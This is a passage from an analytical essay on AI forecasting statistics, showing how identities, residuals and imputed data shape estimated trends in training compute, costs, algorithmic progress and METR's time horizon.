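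The main finding of Cottier and colleagues is that training cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. This growth does not follow from the formula, because chip-hours could have risen, fallen or stayed level. The estimate depends partly on the TPU prices, since leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises it to about 2.9-fold a year. A second method, which multiplied chip-hours by cloud rental prices, gave 2.5-fold growth. Both methods use chip-hours, so their agreement supports the price estimates but not the chip-hour figures.

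Epoch AI calculates the power that a training run draws by multiplying the number of chips by the rated power of each, a server overhead of 1.82, and a data-centre factor that declines 0.8% a year. Among large runs on the same type of chip, power is therefore almost exactly proportional to the number of chips.

Actual spending is less closely tied to compute than these formulas imply. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that paying people to write data costs a lot without using any compute, while generating data by machine uses a lot of compute for little money. The total also depends on what a developer counts. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but according to Casper and colleagues, that figure left out the cost of training another model that V3 learned from. Cottier and colleagues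 found that staff costs, including equity, made up 29–49% of the full development cost of four models.

### Compute inferred from spending or test scores

Some forecasters work in the other direction and infer compute from a budget, as in estimates of OpenAI's research compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training run of each future year by multiplying investment in hardware, performance per dollar and training time. If investment grows threefold a year, performance per dollar improves 30% a year and training time stays the same, compute grows 3.9-fold a year. Plotting this compute against investment gives a perfect power law with an exponent of ln 3.9 ÷ ln 3, or 1.24, because the forecaster assumed constant growth rates for both investment and performance per dollar.

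When compute is estimated from test scores, a plot of scores against compute partly reproduces the curve used to make the estimates. Suppose an analyst has 20 models with known compute, and a straight line through their log-odds scores has an R² of 0.6. The analyst uses this line to infer compute for 20 more models with a similar range of scores. The new points lie exactly on the line, so the slope does not change, but R² rises to 0.8. Averaging over several benchmarks would add some scatter but no information about how scores depend on compute. Epoch AI tells users to exclude compute estimates based on benchmark scores from any analysis of benchmarks and compute.

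Such estimates can also miss improvements in algorithms. If a developer reaches the same score with half the compute, the estimate from the curve will be twice what the new model used. Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more efficient.

### Why the exponents for parameters and tokens add up to one

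An analyst might also ask how developers divide additional compute between larger models and more data, by regressing log N and log D on log C across a database. If C was calculated as 6ND, the two slopes must add up to one, as the slopes for price and quantity on spending did in the earlier worked case. Write n, d and c for the three logarithms, so that c = log 6 + n + d. The least-squares slope of n on c is Cov(n, c) ÷ Var(c), and the slope of d on c is Cov(d, c) ÷ Var(c). Their sum is

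Cov(n + d, c) ÷ Var(c) = Cov(c − log 6, c) ÷ Var(c) = Var(c) ÷ Var(c) = 1

The last step holds because subtracting a constant does not change a covariance. The proof assumes nothing about how developers choose N and D.

In a null model, log N and log D are independent and each has variance s², so Var(c) is 2s² and Cov(n, c) is s². Each slope is then 0.5, and R² is s⁴ ÷ (s² × 2s²), which is also 0.5. Four models are enough to check this, with 1 or 100 billion parameters and 10 or 1,000 billion tokens in every combination. Parameters appear to grow as the square root of compute, even though model size and the amount of data are unrelated.

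If log N and log D still have equal variance but a correlation of ρ, the slopes remain 0.5 and R² becomes (1 + ρ)/2. Developers have increased both N and D over the years, so a correlation of 0.9, which gives an R² of 0.95, would not be surprising. Readers could easily mistake that fit for proof that developers follow a rule for dividing their compute.

The sum can differ from one when the values of C in the database were not calculated from the same N and D but came from another source, such as hardware records. The same can happen with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI counts only the active parameters when it calculates compute for these models. If an analyst uses total parameters in the regression instead, and larger models leave a larger share of their parameters inactive, the slopes will add up to more than one.

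### The experiments of Kaplan and Hoffmann

Controlled experiments can show which division of compute between parameters and tokens works best. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of data and measured their loss, the error in predicting the next token. They estimated which combination gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute, C. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73, so the number of tokens had to grow as C^0.27.

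In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer after training more than 400 models. In one of their methods, they fixed a compute budget C and trained models of many sizes within it, so larger models saw fewer tokens. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones saw too little data. Across nine budgets, the best model size N and the best token count D both grew roughly as C^0.5.

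The identity C = 6ND forces the two exponents to add up to one in these experiments too, because the budget and model size together determine the number of tokens. But it doesn't determine which model size has the lowest loss, so the split between the exponents is an empirical result. A database regression can produce either split even if N and D are unrelated. The exponents would be 0.73 and 0.27 if log N had about 1.6 times the standard deviation of log D, and 0.5 each if the standard deviations were equal.

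Another of Hoffmann's methods fitted a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and finding the N with the lowest loss gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

These exponents add up to one whatever α and β are, so only the measured losses can determine the split. Hoffmann's fit gave 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens. Epoch AI's *All articles* describes a later replication that found problems with that fit. Epoch AI's estimates matched the data better and agreed with Hoffmann's other two methods.

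In 2024, two groups of researchers tried to explain why Kaplan's split was so different. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attributed much of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, and worked mostly with small models, where these parameters make up a large share of the total. Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and traced the difference to the compute used by the last layer and to two training settings. How researchers count parameters and compute can therefore change an experimental exponent considerably, even when the experiment is sound.

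### Growth rates and the leftover factor

As in Shaikh's proof, the growth rates of a product's factors add up in logarithms. Epoch AI's projection treats compute as investment × performance per dollar × training time. Its 2025 figures are growth of 4.6-fold a year for compute and about threefold for investment. Cottier and colleagues cite an estimate that training time grew 1.2-fold a year. In natural logarithms,

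1.53 = 1.10 + 0.18 + 0.25

That leaves 0.25 for performance per dollar, an improvement of 28% a year. Because this figure is calculated as a remainder rather than measured, it includes any error in the other figures. Cottier and colleagues estimated from hardware purchases that investment grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.0. If investment grew 2.5-fold, the remainder is 53% a year, and if it grew 2.1-fold, the remainder is 83%.

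A separate measurement can test the remainder. The 38% a year that Cottier and colleagues used for depreciation came from a study of chips, so it is some evidence that 28% is about right and 83% is too high. But the test is circular if the investment figures come from multiplying the number of chips by their price. Compute is the number of chips times speed, time and utilisation, so dividing it by investment and training time cancels the number of chips and leaves speed × utilisation ÷ price. The remainder then only reproduces the assumptions about individual chips.

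More recent figures need the same caution. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, Anthropic's compute grows 5.2-fold, but that figure is the product of the other two and adds no independent evidence. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while chip capacity grew 2.6-fold. Dividing the first by the second gives a gain of about 1.8-fold in agent work per unit of chip capacity. Epoch AI calculated the 4.6 from chip sales and an index of inference performance, so a close relation between agent capacity and chip capacity would partly reflect the chip sales in both.

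### Price per token and price per task

Buyers of AI services usually pay by the token, but what they want is a completed task:

price per task = price per token × tokens per task

The price per token and the number of tokens used can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. The cost fell roughly threefold while the number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, so the price per token must have been almost three times as high. Tracking only token prices would therefore have suggested that AI was becoming more expensive.

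Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the model's token prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold. Both can be true because the first calculation holds the score fixed, while the second follows the record score as it rises. The increase in cost is less certain because the data contain only seven record-setting models on one benchmark and five on each of the other two.

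The fall in cost at a fixed score also depends on which models the series can include. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, defines the cost at a fixed score as the lowest cost at which a model reaches it. This cost is finite only if the model can reach the score, so a series for a difficult score starts when some model first succeeds, often at great expense. This may be one reason why Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

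Their main regressions also left out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. This filter can make prices appear to fall even without technical progress. Suppose every new model of a given quality has a price drawn at random from a fixed range of $1 to $100, evenly on a logarithmic scale. The first model typically costs $10, but the cheapest of nine typically costs about $1.60. If the other eight arrive within a year, the lowest price falls about sixfold. Buyers do benefit, but the rate of decline comes from the number of new models, not from better technology.

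| Benchmark | Yearly fall, filtered models | Yearly fall, all models | 90% interval, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.1 to 6.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 7.0-fold | 3.7 to 13.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 0.4 to 6.9 |

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the decline is slower among all models because developers also pursue other aims, such as speed. Prices for science and mathematics still fell substantially without the filter. The software data are too sparse to show a decline.

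Gundlach and colleagues isolated algorithmic progress by using only open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Removing the effect of cheaper hardware left about threefold, which they interpret as better algorithms. Any error in the hardware figure therefore changes this estimate. They multiplied by 0.7, as if hardware costs fell 30% a year, but their source is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year". A 30% improvement in performance per dollar lowers cost by only 23%, and dividing by 1.3 instead gives about 3.5-fold for both benchmarks.

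The choice of models matters more. Without the filter, the science price for open-weight models fell only 1.2-fold a year. Removing hardware's contribution leaves a factor of 0.85 a year, which would mean that algorithms got worse. The 90% interval, 0.43 to 1.70, includes some progress but excludes a threefold gain. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a separate study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, after adjusting for hardware. That is roughly 1.8-fold a year, which supports progress slower than threefold a year.

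The tasks measured in a "price per task" series may also change over time. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rising cost per task to models completing longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time, and that this ratio has not risen. If the tasks get longer each year, their average price can rise while the price per hour's worth of work stays the same.

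Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied listed prices across the market instead of tracking the lowest price for each score. At constant capability, the natural log of the price per token fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89) from January 2025 to July 2026, or about 40% a year. An index that follows the same models from month to month fell by only 0.07. The paper's first version gave a quality-adjusted decline of 0.73 because it included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu used live web pages instead of archived ones. Among the 203 models priced in both July and August, the median price change was zero, so Zhu attributes the index's fall in August to the change of source.

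The first version also claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Zhu has since withdrawn this claim because the direction of the trend depends on the regression window. A rolling-window series can begin only once the first window is full, so the choice of window also determines the starting month. All three series below end in July 2026.

| Method | Series begins | Yearly change in log price per task | 95% interval |
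|---|---|---|---|
| One regression over all months | April 2025 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| Seven-month windows | September 2025 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| Thirteen-month windows | March 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The three central estimates correspond to annual changes of +36%, +120% and −38%. Every interval includes zero, so none of the estimates establishes a rise or a fall.

The main problem is that Zhu applied token counts measured once, in July or August 2026, by the analytics company Artificial Analysis to all earlier months. For a model on sale in two months, the price per task therefore changes by the same percentage as the price per token. When both regressions use the same observations, the trend in price per task equals the trend in price per token plus the trend in token counts at constant capability. The trend in token counts can come only from models entering or leaving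 the market, because each model's count is fixed.

Zhu's results therefore can't confirm or refute the rapid declines that others have found in the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, Zhu cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models used for that estimate's cost frontier from April 2025 to July 2026. Zhu recommends measuring token counts every month, which would show whether individual models are using more or fewer tokens for the same work.

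## Inferring causes from parallel trends in compute, algorithms and capability, 2020 to 2026

AI models became more capable in the same years in which developers trained them with more compute and found better ways to use it. To compare the two contributions, forecasters combine them into effective compute:

effective compute = A × C

C is physical training compute, and A is a multiplier for better algorithms and training data. If a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach with old methods takes 10^25 FLOP with new ones, A has risen tenfold.

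Analysts can estimate C from chips or parameters, but they can't observe A, so they usually calculate it from the progress that compute leaves unexplained. Suppose capability rises by k points whenever the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by one. Then

yearly growth of ln A = yearly gain in capability ÷ k − yearly growth of ln C

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this calculation with Solow's residual, his measure of technical progress. As with any residual, errors in the other figures end up in A.

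### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 points a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year (1.39 in natural logarithms), the growth of A depends on k as follows.

| Assumed k | Yearly growth of ln(A × C) | Implied yearly growth of A |
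|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 4.58 | 24-fold |
| 0.168 | 3.27 | 6.6-fold |
| 0.20 | 2.75 | 3.9-fold |
| 0.40 | 1.38 | none |

All four rows fit the same history equally well. When compute and algorithms both improve steadily, a regression of capability on compute and time can't determine k.

Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from models of different sizes that shared the same algorithms and data. They had enough data for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. With that average, A grew about sixfold a year among the most capable models.

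This is better evidence than a regression over time, because compute varies within a family while the algorithms stay the same. But the estimate of how much compute and algorithms each contributed across the whole industry depends on 12 models from one company. Used separately, the three families give growth of fivefold, fourfold and 20-fold a year, with intervals running from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

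### Estimates from twofold to 60-fold a year

Another method avoids k. The analyst picks a level of performance and records how much compute developers needed to reach it in successive years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes how Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used this method in 2020 on 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. The result depends on the level chosen. If the level is easy, early models can reach it with a little more compute, so algorithms seem to matter less. Algorithms seem to explain almost everything when the level is so hard that early models might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

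*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the method to many capability levels. For each level on a benchmark index, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines gives algorithmic progress of 16-fold a year, while an average of the same lines with subjective weights gives about 60-fold.

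Catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match earlier models, may also be easier than progress at the frontier. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capability with about 3% of its training compute. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because the larger model's compute doesn't count towards the small model's total.

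Critics of the 60-fold figure add that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models may also reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with compute during use. Compute estimates for proprietary models are also weak, although a reply in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites rates of 17- to 26-fold at capability levels that don't include those models.

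Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked which inventions produced that gain. They retrained small models without particular improvements and measured how much more compute the models needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they did not test raised the total to about 76 times.

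They then trained the Transformer and the older design it replaced, the LSTM, at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this advantage to the compute of 2023 brings the total gain to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and Hoffmann's division of compute between parameters and tokens, two changes whose benefit depends on scale.

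If gains depend on scale, A can rise when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that share one modern design while their training compute grows about fourfold a year. Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency of these models rises 63% a year. Measured against a slightly older Transformer, it doesn't rise at all. Since 1.63 is about 4.1^0.35, the first measurement amounts to

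A = constant × C^0.35

A plot of A against C would then show a perfect power law, and measured algorithmic progress would stop on the day compute stopped growing.

These results depend heavily on extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments with LSTMs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the largest gains appear. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may account for much of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because compute was growing. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might look for and find other kinds of improvement.

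| Estimate | Yearly growth of A | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | none |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, forecast for the following year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The estimates cover different years and different parts of training, so they don't all contradict one another. Epoch AI's best guess, for example, includes the further training that turns a language model into a reasoning model. But the ranges show that the data leave the growth rate very uncertain. Many statistical estimates also assume that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

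Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that agree closely: a halving of the required compute every eight months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, and the threefold figure from falling prices in *The Price of Progress*. The last figure depends on which models the analyst includes, as the previous section explained.

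### Returns to research

Forecasters also want to know how much faster algorithms would improve if companies put more into research. The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the input to research, such as staff or compute for experiments, and θ is a constant. If β is above zero, further improvements get harder to find. If λ is below one, doubling the input at a given moment less than doubles the pace. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

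g(A) = θ·A^(−β)·E^λ

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

growth rate of g(A) = λ·g(E) − β·g(A)

When A grows faster than (λ/β)·g(E), the right-hand side is negative and growth slows. When A grows more slowly than that, growth speeds up. Growth therefore settles where the right-hand side is zero:

g(A) = (λ/β)·g(E)

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If A triples every year while research input quadruples, the ratio is ln 3 ÷ ln 4, or 0.79. If input only doubles, the ratio is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or 1.58.

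When growth is steady, the data identify only the ratio λ/β. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.63 gives 0.79, and so does a λ of 1 with a β of 1.26. Like Sahal's formula, this one gives a number even if neither series affects the other.

In some models of automated research, a ratio above 1 means that progress accelerates by itself. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and tripling A lets them do three times as much of it. E is then proportional to A, which turns the growth equation into

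g(A) = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β, growth speeds up as A rises. Growth then follows von Foerster's population equation, with λ − β in place of B. The steady growth of the past can at best show whether λ exceeds β, not by how much, so it can't show how quickly growth would accelerate. If λ/β is 1.58, for example, λ − β is 0.37 when λ is 1 and 0.18 when λ is 0.5.

Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors divided growth rates in this way in a 2020 study of several industries. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) summarises the study as finding that research effort rose while its productivity fell. Bloom and his co-authors left out some cases because they could not construct a matching series for research input. One was the price of light, because it fell through advances in generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

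Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the ratio of growth rates a "naive" method that gives rough estimates. They describe how much the estimate depends on the choice of input. For computer chess, an analyst could count only the people who work on the leading programs or all researchers who work on game-playing programs. In a new field the narrower group often grows much faster, which lowers the estimated return.

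A stricter test is whether including research input fits the data better than a model in which λ is zero. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of input improves the fit significantly. In those cases, the data are about equally consistent with progress that depends on research input and progress that depends only on time, so the result doesn't show that research is useless.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return for AI at exactly 1. They assume that A triples each year and that research effort triples too, based on the growth of staff and chips. They then ask how much each point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research effort for progress to sustain its own acceleration. In their model, a rise of one in ln A adds about 6.5 points to the index, so the condition is

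return to research × proportional gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

With a return of 1, each point must add about 15% to research effort. Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak at present but is growing stronger.

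That conclusion depends on the residual. If A grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still triples, the return is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, and the same 9% exceeds it. But the 9% may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and it concerns only staff, who are one input to research. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the estimated return. Cunningham and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months.

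### From parallel trends to a causal claim

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the same research model to predict how capability would change if compute grew more slowly. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

Whitfill and colleagues begin by noting that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that OpenAI's total research and development compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. The compute series is partly imputed. They took OpenAI's spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars to FLOP with some guesswork about chips, prices and utilisation.

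They then assume that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, so Y = F(A × C) for some function F. They also assume that algorithms improve according to the research model above, with compute for experiments as the only input E. Finally, they assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute, and that A is already growing at its steady rate.

The rest is algebra. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

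g(Y) = γ·[g(C) + g(A)]

Substituting (λ/β)·g(E) for g(A), and using the constant shares, gives

g(Y) = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g(total compute)

Because g(Y) and g(total compute) were both constant, γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the growth of the time horizon is causally proportional to the growth of compute, so that halving compute growth would also halve the growth of the time horizon.

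The two facts alone would produce a power law between compute and the time horizon, like any two exponential trends. The word "causally" comes from the assumption that algorithms improve only because companies spend compute on experiments. Suppose instead that A grows at a steady rate a for other reasons, such as ideas that need time to mature. Then

g(Y) = γ·[g(C) + a]

This is also constant when compute grows steadily, so it fits the past equally well.

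Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45. If training compute grows fourfold a year and the time horizon doubles every seven months, the residual formula implies that A grows about 3.4-fold a year. If compute growth then slows to twofold a year, which is half the earlier rate in logarithms, their model forecasts that the doubling time will rise to 14 months. If A instead keeps growing as before, the doubling time rises to only nine and a half months.

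Their own estimate for A, from METR's data and Epoch AI's compute figures, is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. They note that the estimate closely matches the threefold figure from the 2024 study by Ho and others, but the interval is wide enough to be consistent with almost every estimate in the earlier table.

### The test within model families

Whitfill and colleagues tested one step of the argument, that γ is constant. If F is a power law, models that use the same algorithms should fall on a straight line on a plot of log time horizon against log compute. They used Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model family.

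The test had 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. Most of the time horizons were imputed from benchmark scores. For Llama, Whitfill and colleagues also had direct measurements on METR's tasks, though these were made less carefully than METR's usual ones. They fitted a single slope to all the points, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation left after fitting the constants (R² of 0.906).

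The points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained its larger Llama models on the same amount of text as the smaller ones, which is an inefficient way to use more compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, according to Hoffmann's formula. R² rose to 0.949. A curve that flattens as compute grows fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

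This is evidence about γ, because the algorithms within a family stay the same while compute varies over about four orders of magnitude. However, a range that wide makes a high R² easier to obtain, and there are only two families. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, and acknowledge that it can't distinguish their model from others in which γ is constant. These include the alternative in which A grows exogenously, which the comparison can't rule out because it holds algorithms fixed and so can't show what makes them improve.

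The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. Under the model, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because they come later, when compute is growing slowly. If γ declines as compute grows, a one-week time horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

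Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out self-accelerating progress on fixed hardware, because it doesn't let extra labour, human or artificial, speed up research. They also say they can't guarantee that the relation will hold beyond their 2019 to 2025 data. When they let staff contribute to research as well, using one estimate of how much staff matter at OpenAI, they found that halving compute growth would reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, rather than 50%. But in that version too, algorithms improve only as fast as companies add inputs.

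### Time or compute on the horizontal axis

Some forecasters think a straight line in calendar time will predict the time horizon better than any line in compute. They accept that the trend would break if investment stopped or if AI began to speed up research greatly. Otherwise, they would extrapolate the same line even if investment changed moderately.

One of them offered an informal comparison with semiconductors, using a plot generated by the AI model Claude. Up to about 2010, progress in chips fit a straight line poorly when plotted against the industry's yearly revenue and investment, much better against cumulative investment, and slightly better still against the year. The argument is that a forecast made in 1990 and based on yearly investment would have been inaccurate.

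Cumulative investment is as hard to tell apart from time as cumulative production is, so the year's slightly better fit is only weak evidence about causes. Yearly revenue fits poorly, but this doesn't show that investment was unimportant, because revenue rises and falls with the business cycle while a new generation of chips depends on many years of earlier spending. The years after 2010 should be more informative, because growth slowed. The forecaster conceded that cumulative investment would probably fit those years better, but suggested that investment had slowed because progress had.

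Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't alter a trend that a large change would disrupt. The answer was that much progress is serial, meaning that some steps have to wait for others however much money is available. Chipmaking offers some support. Researchers demonstrated an early form of extreme ultraviolet lithography in 1986, but it took decades to make the technique practical. Manufacturers now use it for the most advanced chips. On this view, the many influences that push the trend up or down roughly cancel unless one becomes very large. That may describe the past fairly, but it doesn't explain why the influences would keep cancelling.

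A third participant rejected the analogy, arguing that chip production follows an experience curve but the time horizon depends on the scale of training, so the horizontal axis should be some measure of compute. The experiments within model families support this, since larger models trained with the same methods have longer time horizons. They are good evidence against a trend that depends only on the date, but not against one in which algorithms improve over time and compute also contributes.

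### What a slowdown in compute would reveal

The competing views give different forecasts once compute growth changes. The table continues the earlier example, in which compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year.

| Assumption | Doubling time of the time horizon | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms depend only on compute | 14 months | 3.3-fold |
| Algorithms advance with time, compute also matters | 9.5 months | 5.7-fold |
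| Calendar trend continues unchanged | 7 months | 10.8-fold |

If the measured time horizon were off by a factor of two, neighbouring rows would be hard to tell apart, but the first and last would still be distinguishable. The first row also assumes that algorithmic progress slows immediately, whereas in the research model it adjusts gradually, at a speed that depends on λ. After this slowdown, half of the adjustment would take about seven months if λ is 1 and 14 months if λ is 0.5. The first year could therefore resemble the middle row even if the first row is correct. But the delay would let analysts estimate λ and β separately, which they cannot do from steady growth.

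An earlier change in pace partly tests whether growth in the time horizon is strictly proportional to growth in compute. Ho and colleagues found that the growth of frontier capability nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. They cite a similar change in the time horizon, whose doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four. If strict proportionality holds, compute growth should have risen by a similar factor, but Whitfill and colleagues treat the growth rates of both compute and the time horizon as constant through 2025. Ho and colleagues attribute the faster progress to reasoning models, which were an algorithmic advance. However, the evidence for a break is not strong, because their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

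In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely reason. This is hard to reconcile with a forecast based on compute. If training compute stayed constant while compute for experiments kept growing, the formula of Whitfill and colleagues, with their λ/β of 0.95, implies that the time horizon would grow at about half its former rate.

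This does not yet refute their forecast, because the forecast concerns total compute for research and development, and training runs are only a small part of that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and another that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. They also say that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. The slowdown in OpenAI's projection does not begin until about 2028, so data from 2026 can't show how the time horizon responds to a slowdown.

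## How the scoring scale shapes trends in AI capability, 2025 and 2026

Whitfill and colleagues designed their model to explain METR's time horizon. But METR calculates the horizon from test results with a formula, so part of its steady growth could come from the scale, just as the examination marks formed a straight line once the examiner converted them to log-odds. Critics began making this argument in late 2025, and the dispute soon spread to Epoch AI's capability index.

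### From test results to a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For the other tasks, it relies mainly on expert estimates. The current suite has 228 tasks, ranging from single software actions that take about a second to projects that take more than 20 hours.

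Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times. METR assumes that the probability of success, P, depends on the human time t as

P = σ(α·(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

It fits h and α separately for each model so that the observed successes and failures are as likely as possible. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope α measures how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

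The formula is easier to interpret as odds. The odds of success are (h/t)^α. If α is 1 and h is one hour, the model has 4 to 1 odds (80%) of completing a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 odds (20%) of completing a four-hour task. Actual curves can be shallower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies an α of about 0.6.

The horizon is closely related to a simpler number, the share of all tasks that a model completes. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one second and 30 hours, a range that contains 16.7 doublings. If a model completes every task up to length h and none beyond it, each doubling of h adds 1/16.7 of the tasks, or six percentage points, to its score. A logistic curve gives almost the same result away from the ends of the range, because the failures on tasks shorter than h balance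 the successes on longer ones. Therefore

h ≈ constant × 2^(S/6)

where S is the score in percentage points. METR's tasks are not spread quite this evenly, but its data show about the same rate. A participant in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, gave scores of 66% for OpenAI's o3 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The formula predicts that nine more points will make the horizon 2.8 times as long, and the participant put the actual ratio at about three.

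### The tautology dispute

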